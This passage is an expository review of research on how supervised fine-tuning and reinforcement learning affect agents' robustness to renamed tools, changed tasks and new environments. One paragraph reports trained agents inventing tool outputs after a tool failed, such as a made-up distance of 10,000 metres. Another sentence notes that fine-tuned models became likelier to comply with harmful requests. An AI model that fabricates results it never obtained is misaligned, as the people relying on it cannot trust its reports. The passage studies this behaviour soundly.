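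Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from AgentGym. WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both benchmarks. All the trained agents had learned by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence only about imitation.

### Trained agents and untrained controls

Renaming the actions is a useful test of agent training only if models without that training can cope with the new names. In AgentBench's WebShop, most of them could. GPT-3.5 rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.3 to 44.3 and 38.3. All three AgentLM models, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, ended below 5. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because the controls come from other model families and do not include Llama 2, the base model for AgentLM.

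The AgentGym half has a better control, because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models themselves and tested each one before and after. These are Qwen3-8B's scores in four of the environments.

| Environment | Untrained, original names | Untrained, synonyms | Untrained, symbols | Trained, original names | Trained, synonyms | Trained, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
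| SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| TextCraft | 70.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the agent's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10.5 points with synonyms and 14.5 with symbols. In SciWorld, training raised the score by 26.1 points with the original names but only 11.8 with synonyms and 8.7 with symbols. All four models lost more points from new names in SciWorld after training, between 21 and 31 on average, compared with 4 to 7 before it.

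On WebShop, by contrast, Qwen3-8B kept about nine-tenths of its training gain, although AgentLM-14b had lost nearly everything there. The AgentGym training set contains 3,930 WebShop rollouts and the AgentLM one only 351, which may explain some of the difference. The base model matters too. Gemma3-4B had the same AgentGym training as Qwen3-8B, but its score fell from 85.8 to 50.6 with synonyms.

The logs show that the trained agents often failed by reverting to old commands. In one WebShop rollout, the agent kept typing "click" even though its instructions listed only "find" and "press" and the environment corrected it each time. In SciWorld, the trained Qwen3-8B issued an average of 3.7 old commands per task after the switch to synonyms and 6.7 after the switch to symbols, while the untrained model issued almost none. Gemma3-4B showed the opposite pattern in WebShop, reverting to an old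 command about four times per task with synonyms but less than once in ten tasks with symbols. Familiar-sounding words may have cued the old habit more strongly than symbols did.

Gu and colleagues explain the differences between environments by how many commands an agent has to learn and how many rollouts it learns them from. SciWorld has 26 commands and ALFWorld 13, while TextCraft has 3 and WebShop 2. They argue that with few commands and many rollouts, the agent can learn what each command means, and that otherwise it relies on the wording. They suggest splitting long rollouts into simpler ones that each practise a single tool. Their data only partly support this explanation. AgentBench's WebShop also has two commands, yet it produced the largest falls in score. A weather environment with 19 tools and only 311 training rollouts produced no clear fall, although its test has only 20 tasks,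 so a single task changes the score by 5 points.

The dependence can also grow and then shrink during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentLM data and tested it after each one. In a database environment, the score with the original names rose early on, while the scores with new names fell and later recovered. In SciWorld, the gap persisted through all eight passes. A developer who chooses a checkpoint only by its score on the original interface could therefore pick one of the more brittle ones.

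### When a rewrite changes the difficulty

Renaming sometimes changes a task's difficulty, although it is not meant to. GPT-5-mini, one of the untrained controls, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 in AgentBench's WebShop when symbols replaced the names. Some of AgentLM-14b's fall with symbols may therefore be unrelated to its training. The synonym result is stronger evidence, because GPT-5-mini lost only 2 points with synonyms while AgentLM-14b lost 57.

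Renaming actions makes TextCraft harder partly because the program replaces an action name wherever the word occurs, including in the explanatory text. The agent now reads "You can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2", which has lost some of the original description's meaning. Among the untrained models, Gemma3-4B fell from 42 to 24 with these instructions, while Qwen3-14B rose from 75 to 81.

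New names can also make a task easier. In BabyAI, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 46.8 with the original names, 58.2 with synonyms and 71.1 with symbols. The design does not explain the 24-point gain from the original names to symbols.

When the interface changes, the change in a trained model's score has to be compared with the change in the same model's score before training. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 22.9 points after training and 7.0 before it, so about 16 points of the loss are attributable to the training. This comparison doesn't work when the untrained model starts near zero, because its score can barely fall.

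A small Δ can also mislead. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the trained Qwen3-14B scored 32 with the original command names, 32 with synonyms and 20 with symbols. Renaming the commands made fairly little difference, but the untrained model scored 100, so training had damaged the agent's play under all three sets of names. In the SQL environment, no model scored above 17 under any interface, so renaming the commands could not lower scores by much.

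### Which name does the agent prefer?

PIPE's other measurement gives the agent a choice. Gu and colleagues list two names for every action, the original and a synonym, and tell the agent that both work. They then count how often it uses each. If the agent uses the old names n_old times and the synonyms n_syn times in a task, its Interface Reliance (IR) over K tasks is:

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log( (n_old + α) ÷ (n_syn + α) ) )

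The constant α, set to 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means the agent has no preference between the original name and the synonym, and an IR of 3 means it uses the original name about three times as often in a typical task. The whole test runs twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, so that the order of the list does not decide the result.

The logarithm keeps a few extreme tasks from dominating the average. Suppose an agent uses the old names 20 times and no synonyms in one task, and one synonym and no old names in another. With one added to each count, the ratios are 21/1 = 21 and 1/2 = 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost entirely because of the first task, while the formula gives √(21 × 0.5), about 3.2.

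In SciWorld, training raised the IR of Qwen3-8B from 0.53 to 2.65 and that of Gemma3-4B from 0.88 to 7.69. Both models favoured the synonyms before training and clearly favoured the old names afterwards. A mid-sized AgentLM model had the highest IR, 15.5, in AgentBench's ALFWorld. That test changed the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which precede the agent's reasoning and its command. The agent therefore depended on the format of its replies, but the value does not measure whether it understood its tools.

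The WebShop values are harder to interpret. The two AgentLM models tested there have IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, which Gu and colleagues read as a weak preference. But the AgentLM models' performance collapsed when one of the names disappeared, which should not happen to an agent that uses both freely. One possible explanation is that an agent that issues no recognisable command under either name also gets an IR of (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 1. IR cannot distinguish this from an even choice, so it should be reported with the task scores and the number of valid commands.

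### BabyAI's list of valid actions

It is easier to see that an agent fails under a new interface than to show which part of the old interface it depended on. For example, Xi and colleagues' 7B model performed much worse in WebShop after training in BabyAI. They attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI gives on each turn.

If this explanation is right, an agent trained in BabyAI without the list should do better in other environments than one trained with it. If both agents are then tested in BabyAI with the list hidden, the performance of the one trained with it should drop more.

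A student project at Stanford University tested both predictions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One copy trained with GRPO in the usual BabyAI interface, which includes the list. The other trained without the list and saw only a few fixed examples of the command format at the start. Both improved about equally in BabyAI, from 27.3 to 32.1 with the list and to 32.3 without it. In ALFWorld, both scored 1.3%, the same as the untrained model, and adding a BabyAI-style list there did not help either. If anything, training made the model less dependent on the list. When the students hid it in BabyAI, the untrained model fell from 27.3 to 18.8, while the copy trained with the list fell to 27.3 and the other copy to 28.1.

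This is weak evidence against the explanation. It comes from one training run per condition, and the gain in BabyAI was only about 5 points, so there was little learned behaviour to examine. The success rate in ALFWorld was 1.3%, or one game in 80, which is too low for a fall to show. Most importantly, the project did not test the 7B model in WebShop, which is the case that needs explaining. Xi and colleagues' own 3B model improved in WebShop after BabyAI training, so a 3B model may not have the problem. The decisive experiment would be to train the 7B model with and without the list and test both copies in WebShop.

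### The same changes after imitation and after reinforcement learning

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended perturbation tests to reinforcement learning in their OpenAgent study. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, then tested both under the same perturbations.

The agent answers questions about places in Beijing. The researchers scrambled the places' names and phone numbers so that the model could not already know the answers. The agent has 12 tools, each of which converts one kind of information into another. To locate a place from its phone number, for example, it looks up the name for that number and then the coordinates for that name. The 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks use places from separate parts of the database. Each task takes one to six steps.

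The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. Where Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time, the figure is an average over those tools.

| Change | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym replaces a tool's name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random code replaces a tool's name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name now belongs to a different function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
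| Discount in a price tool changes | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Tool fails and the error names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Long, irrelevant chatter surrounds the request | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Same kinds of tools, but for medical registration | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Tools work in the reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Each accuracy in the table is calculated over all 880 tasks, many of which never need the changed tool, so the losses on the tasks that do are larger than the table shows.

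The GRPO agent handled new tool names well, losing about 1 point with synonyms and 5 with random codes, whereas the SFT agent lost 4 and 17. Both agents had more trouble with misleading names. In that test, a familiar tool keeps its name but gets a new description, for example that it returns only the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. A tool with an unfamiliar name takes over the old function. Both agents sometimes still called the familiar tool.

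The price test shows how a model can keep using an old rule after the description changes. In training, the tool for adult tickets returned half the original price and the tool for child tickets returned a fifth. In the test, the factor became a tenth. One SFT rollout contained the correct new factor and the expression 18.8 ÷ 0.1, but gave the result as 94 instead of 188. The old factor for child tickets gives 94 (18.8 ÷ 0.2).

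When a tool failed and the error message named a replacement, the GRPO agent usually switched at once. Lv and colleagues score how quickly an agent switches as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of failed attempts with the old tool. An agent that switches after one failure gets 1, and one that switches after two gets about 0.37. Across the three tools, the GRPO agent scored at least 0.99 and the SFT agent between 0.12 and 0.32. The untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, so fine-tuning on clean demonstrations had removed an ability the model already had. Lv and colleagues' explanation is that the SFT agent never had to react to a failure, because the demonstrations contained none, while the GRPO agent lost reward whenever it ignored an error.

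GRPO was not more robust in every test. When chatter surrounded the request, the GRPO agent's accuracy dropped by 30 points and the SFT agent's by 7, which left the GRPO agent 14 points behind. Both agents also did poorly when a tool returned nothing, because an empty reply doesn't indicate what to do next.

Both agents also failed badly when the tools were reversed. During training, the tools form a one-way circle from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number back to name. The test reverses the circle, and the tool descriptions reflect this, but the agents often acted as though the old connections still existed. Between steps 40 and 280 of training, the GRPO agent's ordinary accuracy rose from 54.0% to 91.4%, but its accuracy with reversed tools rose only from 37.4% to 43.6%, about a sixth as much.

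The SFT agent's 39.7% in this test is uncertain because the same run scored 16.9%, 13.4% and 15.1% at its three earlier checkpoints, all below the untrained model, and then jumped without an obvious reason. The near-tie between SFT and GRPO may therefore depend on when training stopped.

The GRPO agent lost less than 4 points in the medical registration test, which changes every name and topic but leaves each tool connecting the same kinds of information. It lost 48 points when the tools' connections were reversed and the subject stayed the same. Together, these results suggest that the agent had become largely independent of the wording but still relied on the order in which its tools used to fit together.

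Both trained agents also handled unsolvable tasks poorly. Lv and colleagues removed a necessary fact from the question, or made a necessary tool fail when there was no alternative. After such a tool failure, the SFT agent refused to answer in 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. The GRPO agent refused more often, but not reliably. In one rollout, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the broken tool had returned it. In another, the GRPO agent noted that the tool was unavailable and then made up a distance of 10,000 metres. Every training task had an answer and the reward never favoured abstaining, so the agent had no incentive to learn to refuse.

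These results all come from one model and one artificial set of tools. As a check, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a commercial service for driving distances, retrained both agents and found the same broad pattern.

### Training on altered rollouts

If clean demonstrations cause the SFT agent's problems, altered ones might prevent them. Lv and colleagues propose Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, which replaces 30% of the demonstrations with altered versions of three kinds. In the first, an unexpected message, such as a notice that a tool is obsolete, interrupts the rollout, and the demonstration continues with the right correction. The second contains a fatal error followed by a refusal. The third uses reworded tool names and descriptions.

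The table shows the effect after 800 training steps, on the hardest test of each type. The first three columns of results give the change in accuracy relative to the unaltered environment, and the last gives the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent refused. All numbers are percentages.

| Training data | Misleading name | Tool replaced | Order reversed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
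| All three alterations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Unexpected messages only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Training on each kind of alteration mostly fixes the failure it resembles. Agents trained with fatal errors learn to refuse and little else, while those trained with unexpected messages learn to switch tools. This training is useful to a developer who knows what will change, but the improvement is weak evidence of general robustness. Lv and colleagues generated the altered training data without reference to the exact variations in the test, but the kinds of change are much the same in both.

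The reversed order is the exception. Rewording the tools reduced the loss from 28.0% to 10.6%, even though none of the three alterations reverses them. An agent that has to read the descriptions because the names keep changing may also notice when the descriptions specify a new order. The size of the effect is doubtful because the paper's summary figures for replaced and reversed tools do not match the accuracies in its appendix. Lv and colleagues tried the remedy only with supervised fine-tuning, so its effect on a GRPO agent is unknown.

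### Changing what the task requires

Once an agent has worked out that z2 means "click", it can pass a renaming test by replaying a memorised sequence of clicks. To detect this, the experimenter has to keep the interface the same and change which action is correct.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied two models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They distinguish changes that leave the required movement the same, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, from changes that require a different movement. Their "Swap" test swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, and their "Task" test changes the instruction. In simulation, both models performed much better when the required movement stayed the same. In the Swap and Task tests, success was at least 42 points lower than on ordinary tasks.

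The arm usually still moved coherently when it failed. In 381 rollouts of a model called π0.5 under altered instructions or scenes, 69% followed a behaviour from the demonstrations that no longer fitted, or a mixture of such behaviours. Only 4% had no coherent movement. When the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for whichever object was now in the target's old place. The model used its camera to guide the movement, but not to decide which object the instruction referred to.

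Chen and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations, in which each instruction almost always goes with one kind of movement. A model can then match the data by recalling a stored movement for each instruction. To counter this, they add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes, and train on each original together with its counterpart. For π0.5, this raised average success in the Swap test from 36% to 59%, but in the Task test only from 21% to 28%. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from their variety.

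These models learned mainly by imitation, and robot control is fairly different from typing commands. Chen and colleagues report that the model with the added demonstrations kept much of its advantage after further training with reinforcement learning, which evidently did not make up for the missing variety.

### Robust to new names, lost in a new environment

An agent that passes every renaming test can still fail in a new environment, because renaming doesn't change the rules and goals, which the agent has to work out when the environment is unfamiliar. Among Belcamino and colleagues' planning models, even the one trained on arbitrary symbols, which could not have relied on familiar words, produced no valid plan in new domains.

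A model's score can depend on the test setup for reasons other than memorisation. A model might score much higher on a benchmark in a setup adapted to it than in the standard one because the adapted setup makes the tasks easier. To attribute the difference to memorisation, one would need to know that the two setups are equally difficult, and to compare the model with a version that had not trained on anything similar.

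## Whether reinforcement learning memorises less than imitation

In Lv and colleagues' tool experiment, the agent trained with GRPO adapted to new tool names better than the agent trained by imitation. Many researchers would have predicted this, because a January 2025 paper had already claimed that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Later experiments support the more limited claim that reinforcement learning usually generalises better than SFT on a narrow set of demonstrations, but that SFT on enough varied demonstrations can match it. The main experiments use models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

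### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) coined the slogan as the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards, using each exactly once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions state the new values. In the other task, the model follows walking directions through real city streets. It learns to specify turns with compass words such as "northeast", but must use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

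Both tasks come in a text version and an image version. The image versions allow a further test that changes the pictures but keeps the rules. The model trains on black suits and is tested on red ones, or trains on routes in New York and is tested on routes in other cities.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained one copy of it further with SFT and another with proximal policy optimisation, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the results under the changed conditions, as percentages.

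| Test | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation in images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards in images, new suit colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

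Reinforcement learning improved scores in all six tests and further SFT lowered them, but the sizes of these changes need careful interpretation. The navigation scores for new direction words count correct single steps, not completed routes. The percentages for new cities match 3 of 18 routes before further training, 14 after reinforcement learning and 2 after SFT. If the test was that small, the fall after SFT is only one route, though the rise after reinforcement learning is still large. In the text version of the card game, the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the hands with new values.

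Some of the benefit came from letting the model try again after feedback from the verifier on each answer. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one round of feedback, reinforcement learning raised success with new card values by 0.48 points. With ten rounds and the same computing budget, the gain was 5.99 points.

The slogan also omits how much reinforcement learning depended on SFT. Without any SFT, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the card game failed, because the original model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier could not score. When reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old card values. The experiment therefore compares a large amount of SFT with a moderate amount followed by reinforcement learning.

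### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Six months later, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar contrast with more realistic training data. The researchers surveyed more than 20 open reasoning models, then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with SFT to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other was trained with GRPO and rewarded for correct final answers. Each row of the table averages four benchmarks.

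| Benchmarks | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. With the corrected figure, both methods transfer well to other reasoning tasks, and the large difference between them is on tasks that need little reasoning.

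Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from the original. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence was 0.019 after GRPO and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without long reasoning. On a prompt asking for a resignation email, the SFT model that had imitated long reasoning preferred a different word from the original model at 158 places, compared with 14 for the GRPO model. The SFT model's new choices were often words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". The section on forgetting explains why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model.

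Their summary measure, the Transferability Index, is less reliable than the scores themselves. It divides the average relative gain on other benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics, so a model that improves little in mathematics can get a very high value. An SFT model that imitated short solutions gained only 4.6 points in mathematics but scored +741.5 on the index for other reasoning, compared with +79.6 for GRPO. Most of the SFT model's high value came from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7 before training to 69.3 after.

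### Imitation with varied instructions

If every demonstration uses the same instructions, a model can learn to reproduce the demonstrations without using the instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explains the failures of SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban and on the card game used by Chu and colleagues. The Sokoban training data consisted of 3,981 single moves on a 6×6 grid with one box, always with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right".

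As expected, ordinary SFT failed when the instructions gave the moves new names, such as A for up. Lin and colleagues then built an environment that accepted only the old commands, even though the instructions listed new ones. A model that follows its instructions should fail there, but the Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles, almost as many as in ordinary Sokoban. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

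As a remedy, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as the commands in each training example and explained them in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning before each move, and then both changes together. These are the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban, in per cent.

| Training | Original puzzles | Letters as commands | Random symbols as commands | 10×10 grid, two boxes | Inconsistent environment |
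|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT, varied commands | 91 | 92 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 73 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the commands nearly eliminated the failure with new names, even when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. It did not help with larger puzzles, where worked reasoning mattered more.

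In the card game, varying the card values in the training instructions raised the Qwen model's success from 23% to 71% on a test where all face cards counted as 5. On Chu and colleagues' original test, where face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, success rose only from 6% to 7%, probably because numbers above 10 never appeared in training. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations raised success on the original test to 86%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. The lack of reasoning in the demonstrations may therefore explain more of the original result than the fixed instructions do.

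This comparison favours SFT in some ways. Lin and colleagues gave the SFT models varied instructions but report no reinforcement learning runs with varied instructions. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. For every method, they chose the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, so it is a weak baseline.

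The Sokoban table also shows that a lead over SFT is a poor measure of the generalisation gap. With random symbols as commands, reinforcement learning was 55 points ahead of SFT trained on moves alone. On the largest puzzles, however, its success rate fell from 90% to 10%, a gap of 80 points, compared with 79 points for SFT trained on moves alone. Lv and colleagues' GRPO agent likewise handled new tool names but not reversed tools.

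### Is the training objective to blame?

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) defends a stronger version of the slogan, that SFT memorises because of its training objective, whatever the quality of the data. It bases this on Chu and colleagues' finding that SFT still failed when the demonstrations included mistakes. But such demonstrations can be just as narrow as perfect ones if they all follow the same rule. When Lin and colleagues changed the data and kept the objective, the failure with new commands largely disappeared.

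The objective may still contribute. The same paper draws on a proof that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. SFT on a demonstrated answer *y* changes the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) ÷ π(y)

where π(y) is the probability the model gives that answer. Reinforcement learning would produce the same average update if it rewarded the demonstrated answer with 1/π(y) and everything else with 0. A demonstration that the model finds very unlikely, with a probability of 0.01, thus has an implicit reward of 100, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a reward of 2. SFT pulls hardest towards whatever is most foreign to the model.

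A modified version of SFT multiplies the objective by π to remove this effect. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, ordinary SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while the modified version raised it to 8.56%. The exam has only 30 problems, and the result does not show that the modification improves transfer to tasks outside mathematics. The result suggests that demonstrations close to the model's own style are easier to learn from, and later experiments on the source of the data confirm this.

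### Longer training and more solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that some earlier experiments had stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Huan and colleagues had used, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but showed weak transfer to other tasks, as in earlier experiments. When training continued for eight passes, scores on many other benchmarks fell at first, then recovered and finished above those of the base model. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT had lowered the score on the same instruction-following benchmark from 69.2% to 42.3%.

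Repeating training examples helped, even though repetition might be expected to make a model memorise. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples. But at a high, constant learning rate, 16 passes lowered scores both in mathematics and elsewhere.

The benefits also depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems reduced the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark even with the good solutions. It wrote long answers like the teacher's but did not reason as well. The larger models became more likely to reason their way into complying with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO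 on the same problems and for the same number of updates. SFT did better on the five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed. However, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to how it is set up.

Another imbalance is that SFT typically uses one correct solution per problem, while GRPO uses eight attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected this imbalance for Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other benchmarks. Its average score was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after GRPO. The table shows the SFT results for different sources and amounts of data.

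| Who wrote the solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many attempts as GRPO used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With about 138,000 solutions, SFT matched GRPO. More than two thirds of these solutions had wrong final answers, yet including them improved the result, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were right. Training several times on fewer solutions, with similar computation, was less effective. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues, who also found that more examples helped when the number of passes and steps was fixed.

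The 0.6-point lead over GRPO is not meaningful. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the difference is about one standard error. Each method also had only one training run. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5.

The source of the solutions matters more for interpreting the result. At the matched budget, SFT on the stronger model's solutions alone stayed 7 points behind GRPO. It caught up only by imitating a model already trained with GRPO. Imitation can therefore pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to doubt that the SFT objective inevitably causes memorisation, but it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning.

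The 12-benchmark average also mixes reasoning with the ability to answer in the expected form. About 80% of GRPO's gain came from three benchmarks. One is MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give at least 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Because 1.1% is far below guessing, that last model probably seldom gave its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

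Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to its coverage of rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them uncommon. When they removed the rarest methods from the training data, the trained model used rare methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers instead of 108. This shows that the model learns rare methods from its data, but not how much those methods add to overall accuracy. They also prove, for a very small one-layer model, that reinforcement learning learns all correct methods equally while SFT neglects the rare ones. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning can optimise the exact expected reward, but a real agent learns only from its own attempts and may never try a rare method.

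Two other studies also suggest that the choice of training data affects generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), on models that read images and text, attributes part of the advantage to reinforcement learning's emphasis on tasks of medium difficulty and proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) selects varied correct solutions for SFT and finds that the model generalises better after subsequent reinforcement learning.

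### Better habits or better skills

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose that when reinforcement learning does generalise, it mainly changes an agent's behaviour across turns. Their agents type commands in a terminal to edit files, install software or find bugs. They define a skill as the ability to carry out one step correctly, such as writing a search command, and a behaviour as a pattern over several steps, such as checking a result before declaring the task finished. They hold that the agent acquires skills in pre-training and SFT, and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use them.

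One study compared Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further reinforcement learning, on 589 tasks from four benchmarks. GPT-5.4 marked which of 60 skills appeared in each rollout. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and the patterns of which skills occurred together before and after had a correlation of 0.83. However, the agent changed which skills it combined on which tasks. When tasks were compared by the skills used on them, the correlation between their similarities before and after was only 0.27. Some of the difference between the two correlations may be noise, because each pair of skills is compared over 589 tasks, but each pair of tasks over only 60 skills. Running the same checkpoint twice would show how far the correlation falls without any training.

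Yao and colleagues then asked whether skills or behaviours better predict success. One statistical model used the type of task and which skills a rollout contained. Another used 12 behavioural features, such as how often the agent repeated itself. They scored both models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen successful rollout a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. For example, if two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

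Behaviour predicted the agent's success with an AUC of 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 afterwards. The AUC for skills was about 0.55 both before and after.

The comparison supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. The skill features record whether a skill appears, not how well the agent uses it, so a faulty search command counts the same as a correct one. Reinforcement learning could therefore have made many single steps more accurate without changing these features. The behavioural features also leave cause and effect unclear, since an agent may repeat itself because the task is too hard for it.

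Yao and colleagues tested whether the two behaviours that best predicted success also caused it. In one run, they added a small reward for checking the result before finishing. In another, they subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of every turn whose command and reply both nearly duplicated those of an earlier turn. The agent checked more often in the first run and repeated itself less in the second, but only the penalty for repetition noticeably improved success. Perhaps good agents check because they are already close to a solution, or perhaps the reward encouraged superficial checks. A high AUC does not show whether one of these explanations is right or checking has a real benefit.

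Other results do fit the hypothesis. An agent trained with reinforcement learning only on debugging and system administration also improved on data processing and numerical tasks, where that training seems unlikely to have taught it new domain skills. In another comparison, two agents had SFT on about 13,600 rollouts each, one set covering few skills and the other many. They did about equally well after SFT, but after the same reinforcement learning, the one with broader SFT was clearly ahead. This would be expected if reinforcement learning works with skills the agent already has. Even so, the study's best 8-billion-parameter agent, which also benefited from a filtered set of environments, averaged only 19.4 out of 100 on the four benchmarks, up from 12.5 after SFT.

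### Switching internal features off and on

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the change inside the model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with one SFT copy and one reinforcement learning copy of each. They then used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that translates the internal activity of several models into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated how strongly it belongs to the trained model:

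share = size in the trained model ÷ (size in the original model + size in the trained model)

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that almost only the trained model uses it. Most features were near 0.5 for both methods. SFT produced many features above 0.8, most of which appeared early and stayed. Reinforcement learning produced few such features, and the ones that stood out kept changing. This agrees with the smaller shift that Huan and colleagues measured in the models' outputs.

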